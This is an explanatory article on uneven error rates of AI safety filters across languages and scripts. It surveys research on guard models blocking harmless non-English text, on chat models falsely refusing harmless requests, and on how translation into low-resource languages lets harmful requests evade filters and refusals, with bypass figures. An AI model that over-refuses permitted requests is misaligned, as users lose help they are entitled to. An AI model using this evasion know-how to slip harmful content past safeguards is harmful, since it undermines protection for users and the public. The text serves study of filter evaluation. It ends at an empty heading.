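# Unequal false positive and evasion rates of AI safety filters across scripts and languages

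## What safety filters are and how their errors are counted

An AI safety filter is a classifier that scores a text for harm and blocks it when the score passes a set limit. Companies put filters around the chat model, the large language model that writes the answers, so that they can block a request for help with a weapon or fraud even if the chat model would have complied. Developers built and tuned most filters on English. In other languages and writing systems, the same filter may block more harmless text, let more harmful text through, or both.

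### From text to verdict

An input filter checks the user's request before it reaches the chat model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. Blocking a request at the input saves the cost of running the main model, while an output filter can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. Some products run both filters, and others run only one.

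Systems also differ in what happens after a filter flags content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report for an openly released input filter, lists blocking, logging, rerouting and escalation as possible responses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that sent flagged requests to an older, less capable model and notified the user.

Many current filters are guard models, which are language models retrained to classify text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, established the common design. The model's input contains a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", a line naming the violated categories. Since the categories are part of the input, an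 operator can rewrite them without retraining the model.

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and a filter's one-word verdict depends on the probability of "unsafe" as the first token. This probability is the text's score, and the filter blocks text that scores above a set threshold. A text that scores 0.30 passes a filter with a threshold of 0.5 but fails one with a threshold of 0.17. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a Russian and English guard model with a fixed threshold of 0.5 for both languages. *FanarGuard* (2025), a paper on an Arabic filter, set thresholds of 0.14 and 0.17 for two sizes of a rival guard model because those values gave the best results on training data. Lowering a threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. The procedure doesn't guarantee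 that a score of 0.30 represents the same degree of harm in Hindi as in English.

Some guard models offer operators a coarser choice of strictness. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a filter that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. The largest version matched the labels of one English test set better in strict mode and those of another better in loose mode, so some apparent filter errors are disagreements about what counts as harmful.

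### Filter errors and refusals

A chat model can also decline a request without any filter. A refusal by the model and a block by a filter may look alike to the user, but they come from different systems and need different fixes. An operator can adjust a filter without retraining the chat model.

Much of the research on language gaps tested only the chat model. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the XSafety test set, compared how often four chat models gave unsafe answers in different languages. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) observes that existing multilingual benchmarks still treat safety as a matter of refusing or complying. A chat model's higher rate of unsafe answers in Bengali than in English doesn't show that a filter would miss the Bengali requests. Reusing such tests on filters doesn't solve the problem. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia,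 2026), a comparison of 33 filtering systems, points out that the prompts in several well-known refusal benchmarks were optimized against a particular chat model, so a filter's result on them partly reflects that model.

Some guard models label harmfulness and refusal separately. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained a filter for 17 languages that labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The distinction matters because an output filter can wrongly block a refusal, which is itself harmless. In a small Russian test by Oblakov and colleagues, their filter flagged 22 of 40 harmless refusals.

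### The two error rates

A filter's errors fall into two kinds, each with its own denominator:

False positive rate = harmless texts blocked ÷ all harmless texts

Miss rate = harmful texts let through ÷ all harmful texts

Many papers report recall, the share of harmful texts caught, which is one minus the miss rate. On Oblakov and colleagues' main Russian test set, the filter blocked 607 of 8,717 harmless texts, a false positive rate of 7.0%, and missed 364 of 3,162 harmful ones, a miss rate of 11.5%.

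Both formulas need texts whose correct labels are already known. An operator's logs show only how often the filter fired, and *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a description of a filtering system for AI agents, warns against treating block rates as error rates. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 fired in under 5% of sessions at launch, but that figure mixes correct blocks with wrong ones and leaves out harmful requests that passed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports a later fall of about 85% in biology-related interventions. That figure has the same limits, although the company attributes the fall to fewer blocks on benign questions.

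Overall accuracy, the share of all texts that a filter classifies correctly, is a poor guide to its performance in any one language. The following invented counts describe a filter that handles nine English texts for every text in a smaller language, with 10% of the texts in each language harmful.

| | Harmless texts | Blocked | False positive rate | Harmful texts | Missed | Miss rate | Accuracy |
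|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8,100 | 162 | 2% | 900 | 45 | 5% | 97.7% |
| Smaller language | 900 | 180 | 20% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 78.0% |
| Together | 9,000 | 342 | 3.8% | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% | 95.7% |

An operator who looked only at the 95.7% would miss how much worse the filter works in the smaller language. The false positive rate there is ten times the English rate, and harmful text passes eight times as often. A filter that blocked nothing would be 90% accurate in that language, which is better than this filter does.

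The F1 score, the most common headline figure in this literature, has a similar weakness. It is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of blocked texts that are truly harmful), so a filter scores well only if both are high. But it does not show which error a filter makes, and a filter that blocks everything can score well on a test set made up mostly of harmful text. When Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guard models on XSafety, the model with the highest F1, 96.0 out of 100, had blocked every harmless text in the set.

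A filter's false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts it is tested on. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial filter for fraud and bullying on messages in English and several forms of Ukrainian. The filter wrongly flagged 10 of 171 messages that copied a harmful message with the harmful element removed, and none of 358 educational texts, accounts of past incidents and everyday messages. Comparing false positive rates between two languages is therefore fair only if the harmless texts are equally hard to classify in both.

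### Why most blocks can fall on harmless text

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless, even if its false positive rate is low. If a filter with a 5% false positive rate and a 10% miss rate screens 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, it blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 98% of its 5,085 blocks are therefore errors.

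If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *F* the false positive rate and *M* the miss rate, the general formula is:

Share of blocks that are wrong = (1 − *p*) × *F* ÷ [(1 − *p*) × *F* + *p* × (1 − *M*)]

With the same filter and different values of *p*, the results per 100,000 requests are:

| Harmful requests | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
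| 50,000 (50%) | 45,000 | 2,500 | 5% |
| 7,000 (7%) | 6,300 | 4,650 | 42% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 90 | 4,995 | 98% |

Test sets often match the rows near the top of this table, while real traffic is further down. Artificial Analysis used ToxicChat, a test set of real user messages to a public chatbot, in which about 7% of the prompts are toxic. Requests for the most dangerous kinds of help are presumably much rarer than that. At the bottom of the table, where harmful requests are rarest, even a very accurate filter is often wrong when it flags something. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a scam defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts only 0.1% of honest interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, slightly more than half of the defence's interventions are mistakes.

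*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector that usually scored attacks higher than ordinary activity. When attacks made up 2% of cases, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In logs of real chatbot conversations, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that a list of hateful words was right about 1.3% of the messages it flagged.

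The share of blocked requests that are harmless is less useful for comparing languages, though, because it can barely change even when the false positive rate changes a lot. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a filter misses 10% of those, the share is 96% at a false positive rate of 2% and more than 99% at a rate of 20%. Between these rates, the number of harmless requests blocked rises tenfold, from about 2,000 to about 20,000 per 100,000 requests, and the false positive rate reflects that increase.

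### Language, script, romanization and code-mixing

Two texts can mean the same thing and share hardly a character. Here is one question about the weather in several written forms:

| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English | What will the weather be like tomorrow? |
| Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script | कल मौसम कैसा रहेगा? |
| Urdu in its Arabic-based script | کل موسم کیسا رہے گا؟ |
| Romanized Hindi | Kal mausam kaisa rahega? |
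| Code-mixed Hindi and English, in Latin letters | Kal weather kaisa rahega? |
| Code-mixed, in two scripts | कल weather कैसा रहेगा? |

The Hindi and Urdu versions sound almost identical when spoken but use different scripts. Romanization changes the script but not the language. It usually has no fixed spelling, so different writers may spell the same word differently. Code-mixing replaces some words with words from another language, with or without a change of script. Non-English text in Latin letters is not necessarily romanized. Serbian, for example, has both Cyrillic and Latin as standard scripts.

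A filter's rating for Hindi may be based only on Devanagari text, so a careful test measures romanized and mixed forms separately. Tuzhykov reported separate results for Ukrainian in its usual Cyrillic, Ukrainian in Latin letters, Ukrainian mixed with Russian or English, and Surzhyk, an established mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The filter caught at least 95% of harmful messages in each of the mixed and Latin-letter groups, compared with 88.6% in English. The groups had only 83 to 95 messages each, but the results suggest that an unusual written form does not always raise the miss rate.

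### Low-resource languages and the weight of English

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, though researchers set the cutoff differently. *In Data or Invisible* (2026) found one quantitative scheme among the studies it reviewed, by Joshi and colleagues, who classified languages by the number of labelled text collections in two large archives and the number of articles in each language's Wikipedia. A low-resource language can still have many speakers. Yoruba and Javanese each have tens of millions, and *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) gives reasons why researchers describe some widely spoken languages as low-resource, including limited access to digital devices, and text in formats that software cannot easily gather from the web.

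Developers of safety filters need examples labeled for harm as well as ordinary text, and outside English these labeled examples are even scarcer. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for language-model safety, of which 113 (78.5%) were exclusively in English, according to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026). Safety research also concentrates on English. A 2025 survey of nearly 300 safety publications, summarized in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), found that the gap between English and other languages was widening and that even well-resourced languages other than English received little attention.

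English keeps its lead in training data partly because it is the easiest language to start from when producing data in other languages. Of the 1.91 million training examples behind PolyGuard, Kumar and colleagues obtained 1.47 million by machine-translating an English dataset, and they copied the English harm labels onto the translations. The Qwen team also used machine translation, citing the scarcity of multilingual safety data. Unusually, its training set contains more Chinese (26.6%) than English (21.9%). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* names thirteen languages, and all others together make up just 5.6% of the training set, although the filter supports up to 119 languages and dialects.

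### Who bears the errors

False positives affect ordinary users, who mostly write in the language they know. A Yoruba speaker asking about medicine faces the filter's false positive rate for Yoruba, even if the average rate across all users is low.

Attackers have more freedom to choose a language, because machine translation lets them send requests in languages they cannot read. Waibl and colleagues include the use of low-resource languages among the thirteen attack techniques they test. A filter's protection against someone who can switch languages depends on its highest miss rate among the languages in which the chat model can still give a useful answer. In the invented example above, the average miss rate is 8.5%, but the rate for an attacker who picks the smaller language is 40%.

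## Why harmless text in some languages is blocked more often

A filter blocks harmless text when something other than harm pushes the text's score over the threshold. Outside English, the cause may be that the language is rare in the scoring model's training data, that its script appears mainly in harmful training examples, or that the filter was trained on too few harmless examples resembling harmful ones. The effect varies between languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the filter it tested blocked harmless prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic about as often as in English, but blocked those in its Indic and Southeast Asian groups about three times as often as in English.

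### Filters that block improbable text

Some early filters did not assess harm at all. Attackers had begun to attach strings of machine-generated near-gibberish to harmful requests, and in 2023 researchers proposed blocking any text to which a language model assigned too low a probability. The usual measure is perplexity:

Perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) ]

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all the tokens. If the five tokens of a short sentence have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is the fifth root of 1/0.001, or about 4. If each of the five has a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 100, the same as if each token had been picked at random from 100 equally likely ones.

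A model trained mostly on English has little basis for predicting the next word of a Yoruba sentence, so it gives low probabilities to ordinary Yoruba, which can then have the same perplexity as English gibberish. The choice of perplexity threshold can make this worse. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an implementation with the threshold set as low as possible while still letting through every unaltered prompt in the data. If such a procedure uses only English prompts, the threshold ends up just above the highest perplexity among them, regardless of the perplexity of ordinary Yoruba.

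Unfamiliar scripts also produce longer token sequences. Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, start from single bytes and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in their training text. Common English words therefore become single tokens, while words in a rare script stay split into several. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) points out that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early English-centred model, uses six tokens for the three characters of the Chinese greeting 你好吗.

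Splitting a character into several tokens does not by itself raise perplexity, because the formula averages over tokens and the later pieces are often easy to predict from the first. Splitting matters more in a filter that also counts tokens. According to *PAPILLON* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas's 2023 filter counted them because attack prompts tended to be long, whereas many harmless prompts with high perplexity were short. A harmless paragraph in a rare script can be both improbable and long in tokens, so such a filter would classify it as an attack. Jain and colleagues (2023) proposed one filter that scored the whole prompt and another that scored successive chunks of it. The second could block an English message because of a single quotation in another language.

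Published false positive rates for perplexity filters on ordinary non-English text are hard to find, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The closest later measurement is of a simpler filter, which Zychlinski and Kainan built to catch encoded text by counting characters per token. An English passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage took 294 tokens when encoded with a letter-substitution cipher, or 2.1 characters per token. With a threshold of 2.92 characters per token, the filter distinguished about 20,000 English prompts from their encoded versions with 99.8% accuracy.

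In Chinese and Arabic, the same measure was much worse at telling ordinary text from encoded text. One reason is that many Chinese words are only one or two characters long, so ordinary Chinese would average fewer than 2.92 characters per token even if every word had its own token. To fix this, Zychlinski and Kainan also ran GPT-2's tokenizer, which breaks Chinese and Arabic characters into fragments. Each fragment, decoded separately, gives at least one character, so the decoded fragments contain more characters in total than the original text. For text in Latin letters, the two totals are equal. Comparing them identifies text in another script before the filter can misclassify it as a cipher.

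Perplexity filters now offer little protection to offset these false positives. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one on 3,000 records of attacks written in fluent language, and it flagged none of them at any of five thresholds.

### When a script becomes a sign of harm

Guard models classify text by harm category, but their training can teach them to treat a script as evidence of harm. For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful half of their English training data into other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the filter then labelled harmless sentences unsafe with near certainty, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

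Suppose a filter is trained on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests in English, and on 500 harmful requests but no harmless ones in Chinese. For each example, the model incurs a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct label. In English, the penalty becomes small only if the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In Chinese, the model can give "unsafe" a probability of 0.99 every time, whatever the text means, and the penalty falls to about 0.01. Training then has almost nothing left to correct, so the model continues to treat Chinese characters as a sign that a request is unsafe. A test made up only of harmful Chinese requests would not reveal this fault, because a filter that blocks all Chinese text catches every one of them.

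HaloGuard's developers changed what they translated so that every script appeared in both harmful and harmless examples. Their English data consisted largely of matched pairs, each with a harmful request and a harmless one that shared its topic and much of its vocabulary. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with one about fire investigation. The developers translated both requests in each pair into 46 languages.

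In one build, adding harmless translations without limit raised their share of the training pool to 65.6% and made the filter miss more harmful text in English. The developers then capped the number of examples each language could contribute on a topic. The released version's training data is 44.7% harmless translated text, 18.0% harmful translated text and 37.3% English. In five of the six translated language groups, the developers' breakdown shows 2.3 to 2.9 harmless examples for every harmful one, although they describe the balance within each language as roughly one to one.

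### Harmless text close to the boundary

*HaloGuard 1.0* uses the term "baseline false positive" for cases where a filter blocks text that is far from anything harmful, such as a sentence about the weather. A boundary false positive occurs when a filter blocks harmless text that shares its subject and words with harmful text, such as a lesson in chemical safety, a history of terrorism or a plea for help from someone thinking of self-harm.

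Correcting a filter's bias against a whole language takes different training data from correcting its bias against a single word. Harmless small talk in Hindi can teach a filter that Hindi is not dangerous in itself, but no amount of it will teach the filter how to treat the Hindi word for "explosive". If that word occurs only in harmful training examples, the filter can treat it as proof of harm, just as it treated Chinese characters. To correct this, developers need harmless Hindi examples that contain the word, from the news, chemistry lessons or court reports.

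Such examples are scarcer in other languages than in English. HaloGuard's training set had about 214,000 harmless boundary examples in English and roughly 7,000 to 11,000 in each of the other languages, calculated from the proportions its developers give. Nearly all the non-English examples are translations, so they keep the subjects and situations of the English originals. One English category covers violent words used figuratively, such as "kill it in the market". Training a filter on a Tamil translation of that phrase would not teach it to recognize the harmless but violent-sounding idioms that Tamil speakers actually use.

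### HaloGuard's error rates by language group

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives error rates for two sizes of the filter, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

| Language group | False positive rate, 0.8B | False positive rate, 4B | Miss rate, 0.8B | Miss rate, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
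| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| Average | 23.9% | 19.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |

The smaller filter blocked more than two-thirds of harmless prompts in the Indic group, 3.1 times the English rate. The larger one had fewer false positives everywhere, but the rate fell proportionally more in English, so the Indic rate was 3.8 times the English rate. In the same two groups, the filter also missed far more harmful text than in English, so it was worse at telling harmful text from harmless text there, not just stricter.

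The other language groups in the table show little or no excess over English. The Chinese-Japanese-Korean and Arabic-script groups are within two percentage points of English at both sizes, and the European and Semitic group is below English.

The developers report that the smaller filter's false positive rate in these groups is four to five times the English rate, but their English rate, 4.3%, is an average over seven other test sets. The English rate on the test behind this table is 22.1%, so most of the apparent gap comes from the change of test. For the larger filter, the document gives English rates of 2.4%, 3.5% and 4.7% in different places, which is another reason to compare only figures within the table.

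The group names probably also suggest more coverage than the test had. HaloGuard's training data includes eight Indic and six Southeast Asian languages. The developers also used PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set in 17 languages from the makers of PolyGuard, and its only Indic language is Hindi and its only Southeast Asian language is Thai. It has ten languages in the European group, three in the Chinese-Japanese-Korean group, and Arabic and English. Weighting the group rates by those numbers gives:

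(22.1 + 3 × 22.5 + 22.9 + 10 × 16.2 + 68.5 + 62.7) ÷ 17 = 23.9

The same calculation for the larger filter gives 19.2, which also matches the published average. A plain average of the six groups would be 35.8 for the smaller filter. The document presents the table as a separate internal evaluation, so this reading is an inference, but the match at both sizes is hard to explain otherwise. If it is right, the "Indic" rate covers only Hindi and the "Southeast Asian" rate covers only Thai, so the table contains no evidence about Tamil, Bengali, Vietnamese or Indonesian.

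The cause of the high rates in these two groups is less clear than the developers suggest. They believe the filter still penalizes non-Latin script to some extent, but a general penalty should also raise the rates for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, and it does not. Their other explanation is that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups had the smallest shares of harmful examples in training, but their own figures in the following table contradict this. The last column is calculated from the published proportions.

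| Language group | False positive rate, 0.8B | Harmful share of the group's training data | Harmless boundary examples per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 45.4% | 214,000 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 25.4% | 11,400 |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 27.7% | 8,900 |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 26.7% | 7,200 |
| Indic | 68.5% | 28.7% | 8,900 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 30.1% | 8,400 |

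The Indic and Southeast Asian groups had larger shares of harmful examples than the other translated groups. They also had more boundary examples per language than the European group, which had the lowest false positive rate. Hindi and Thai may differ from their group averages, but a simple shortage of examples does not explain the pattern. European languages may need fewer examples because they share words and letters with English, so what the filter learns in English carries over. The translations into Hindi and Thai may also be poorer, or HaloGuard's underlying language model may handle those languages less well. Errors in the test's labels or translations could contribute too.

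The developers propose training the filter on more and cleaner boundary examples for Indic languages. This is reasonable, since the filter clearly blocks too much in those languages. They have not yet published a version trained this way, so the effect is unknown.

### Guard models on text written in each language

Translated tests may also understate or overstate false positives, because translated prompts do not always resemble what speakers write. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided translation in *BABELSAFE*. They collected 17 laws, drafts and guidelines on AI from 13 jurisdictions, used a language model to extract rules from each in its original language, and generated prompts in that language from the rules. The resulting test set has about 20,000 items in 13 language settings, counting Canadian French separately from French.

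The researchers designed the harmless prompts to resemble harmful ones. For each basic harmful prompt, they generated a harmless one by reversing the intent with as few changes as possible. They also rewrote harmful prompts as professional or bureaucratic enquiries and generated harmless versions that still mention the forbidden practice. A filter that reacts to keywords should do badly on both kinds of harmless prompt. Five language models labelled every item, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. When they asked people to label a sample, 81.6% of the individual judgments matched.

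They tested 11 existing filters and two of their own, both called BabelGuard. The rates below combine all 13 language settings.

| Filter | False positives, basic prompts | False positives, rewritten prompts | False positives, answers | Misses, basic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard 1.5B | 19% | 10% | 11% | 65% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46% | 45% | 45% | 54% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3% | 1% | 0% | 66% |
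| Llama Guard 4 12B | 4% | 1% | 13% | 70% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 22% | 2% | 17% | 33% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 16% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 12% | 2% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 5% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 27% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| BabelGuard 1.5B | 13% | 5% | 0% | 17% |
| BabelGuard 7B | 6% | 19% | 0% | 1% |

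A filter can have a low false positive rate because it blocks almost nothing. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked no harmless basic prompts, but it missed 99% of the harmful ones, partly because many of the rules concern matters outside ordinary content moderation, such as hiding a required label on AI-generated content. The smallest Llama Guard blocked 46% of harmless basic prompts and 46% of harmful ones, which is no better than chance. Among the existing filters that caught more than half of the harmful basic prompts, false positive rates ranged from 16% to 27%.

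Wording changed these rates a great deal. PolyGuard-Qwen blocked 22% of the basic harmless prompts but only 2% of the rewritten ones, and it also caught far fewer of the rewritten harmful prompts. Official-sounding language evidently lowered its scores for both. BabelGuard 7B blocked more of the harmless prompts after rewriting, 19% compared with 6%. Its strong overall results are partly due to favourable conditions, because Zhao and colleagues trained it partly on data generated by the same process as the test items and supplied the relevant rule with each item. Among the other filters, only gpt-oss-safeguard also received the rule.

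The rates combine all the languages, so they cannot show whether any filter blocks more harmless text in Turkish than in English. The researchers do give F1 scores by language for BabelGuard 7B, and English has no consistent advantage. On basic prompts, English scores 0.96, and scores across the languages range from 0.95 to 0.99. However, these scores don't cover Hindi, Thai or any other language from the two groups in which HaloGuard did badly.

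### False refusals by chat models

Chat models also refuse harmless requests in many languages. These refusals help show how much language matters compared with other influences, although they are not filter errors.

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 chat models on harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text in 12 South Asian languages. In one version, the model had to reply in a fixed data format and state whether it was refusing, complying or abstaining. In the other, it replied freely. Averaged over the models, the refusal rate with the fixed format ranged from 50% in Bengali to 56% in Odia. With free replies, it ranged from 0% to 5.5%.

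Refusal rates varied much less between languages than between formats or models. With the fixed format, Grok-4 refused 3.6% of the harmless tasks and GPT-4o refused 65.4%, while neither refused any when it could reply freely. Some refusals included the false statement that the user had supplied no text, which looks more like a failure to process the request than like caution. The study has no English results for comparison, and it used only ten harmless free-reply prompts per language, too few for the small differences between languages in that format to mean much. It does show that the test format can cause a high refusal rate in an Indian language.

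Another study, *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026), found less refusal outside English for most of the languages it covered. It asked chat models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. The posts are offensive but the request is harmless, so a refusal is a mistake. In English, nine models refused between about 3% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the collection of posts. The study also tested five models on German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean posts. Spanish had the highest rates, above 40% for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and Chinese had the lowest, down to 0.44% for GPT-4o mini.

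The posts came from a different collection in each language, so these rates reflect the content as well as the language. In English, the share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among refused posts as among all posts, and the share about religion was 1.49 times as high. By this measure, political ideology was the most over-refused topic in French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, while in German it was race and ethnicity. A collection with more political posts would therefore produce more refusals in most of these languages, even if the models treated all languages alike.

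One experiment by Im and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of language. GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite 11.78% of a collection of English posts, but only 1.09% of the same posts machine-translated into Chinese. The translation may have softened some posts, but a tenfold drop suggests that the model reacts less strongly to offensive content in Chinese. The researchers suspect that the low refusal rates in Chinese reflect poor recognition of harm. If so, a model that rarely refuses harmless Chinese requests may also fail to refuse harmful ones.

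## Why harmful requests are missed after translation

A filter misses a translated harmful request when it recognizes harm less well in the new language, so the request's score falls below the threshold even though its meaning hasn't changed. Most filters were trained on examples of harm in a few languages, so how often they miss translated requests depends on how well the underlying language model connects a translation with its original.

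### How a boundary learned in English carries over

A guard model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents features of its meaning, and then classifies the vector. In simplified form, the last step is a weighted sum:

Score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the text's vector, *w* is a set of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until most harmful examples have positive sums and most harmless ones have negative sums. The vectors whose sum is zero form the boundary between the two groups.

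Suppose an English request for help with a burglary has a sum of 2, which gives a score of 0.88. Its Yoruba translation has a different vector, *h* + *d*, so the sum changes by *w* · *d*. If the underlying model learned Yoruba well, the two vectors are close and the score barely changes. The filter can then catch the Yoruba request even if its safety training included no harmful Yoruba text. If the model learned Yoruba poorly and the change is −3, the sum falls to −1 and the score to 0.27, so the request passes a threshold of 0.5. The change can also raise the score, as it did in the early HaloGuard build that treated Chinese characters as a sign of harm.

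*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tested a detector that relies on this closeness, judging a text by how similar its vector is to those of known attacks. The paper measured how well the detector separated harmful from harmless text using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC reached 0.99 on translations of well-known attack templates, but only 0.60 to 0.70 on more varied harmful text. With false positives held to a low rate, the detector caught few of these more varied harmful texts.

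After translation, filters probably miss plainly worded harmful requests more often than stock attack templates because the plain requests start closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless. A stock template looks so unlike an ordinary request that its vector stays on the harmful side even if translation moves it a good deal. A plainly worded harmful request may differ from a harmless one by a single word, so a small shift is enough to move it across the boundary. A filter that passes a multilingual test built from famous attacks may therefore still miss ordinary harmful requests in the same languages.

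### Unsafe answers from chat models after translation

Most studies of translated requests tested whether chat models refused them. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) and *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 gave unsafe answers much more often in low-resource languages than in English.

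Translating a harmful request is now less effective on its own, at least in some tests. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) describes a test in English and four low-resource languages, with every answer read and labelled by people. Harmful answers to single translated requests were generally rare. English had the lowest rate for every model, but the overall difference between languages was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Language mainly affected how often the answers were irrelevant or made no sense.

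Older open models can comply with far more harmful requests in some languages than in English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a much smaller gap for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The Llama result depends on labels from the smallest Llama Guard, which did no better than chance on BABELSAFE's basic prompts.

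A chat model that does not refuse a harmful request may still fail to give useful help. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that three open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, refused many English prompts but no Yoruba ones. When few Yoruba answers were harmful, it was often because the model had not understood the request. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception, as it understood requests well and gave few harmful answers in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

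*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports the widest test so far, covering ten widely used chat models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Welo Data (2026) lists Migone as its vice-president of research and innovation, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject because it supplies multilingual training data. An earlier release of the study covered 210,000 model-prompt pairs, according to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*. If these were spread evenly, each model would have received about 266 prompts in each language.

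Migone counted only requests that a model had already answered safely in English:

Bypass rate = requests answered safely in English but unsafely in the other language ÷ all requests answered safely in English

Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The denominator excludes requests that a model would have answered unsafely even without translation, so a model that answers unsafely in every language does not get a high rate for that reason alone.

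The same condition excludes every case in which translation made the model safer. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 requests unsafely in English and 20 unsafely in another language, and that 7 of those 20 were answered safely in English. The bypass rate is 7 out of 70, or 10%, even though the model gives fewer unsafe answers in the second language. Chance also raises the rate. A model with a random 10% chance of answering any request unsafely, whatever the language, would have a bypass rate of 10%. Chance probably can't explain rates of 22% to 44% in models that answer nearly all English requests safely. But these rates are not differences between the unsafe-answer rates in two languages, and comparing them with such differences would overstate the gap.

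The bypasses were concentrated in some language families, a pattern broadly shared by the ten models. Migone could not fully separate this pattern from the effect of degenerate translations, which affected some languages more than others. The pattern still differed between models after every control, although the models' overall ranking was unstable.

### Chat models that fail most in English

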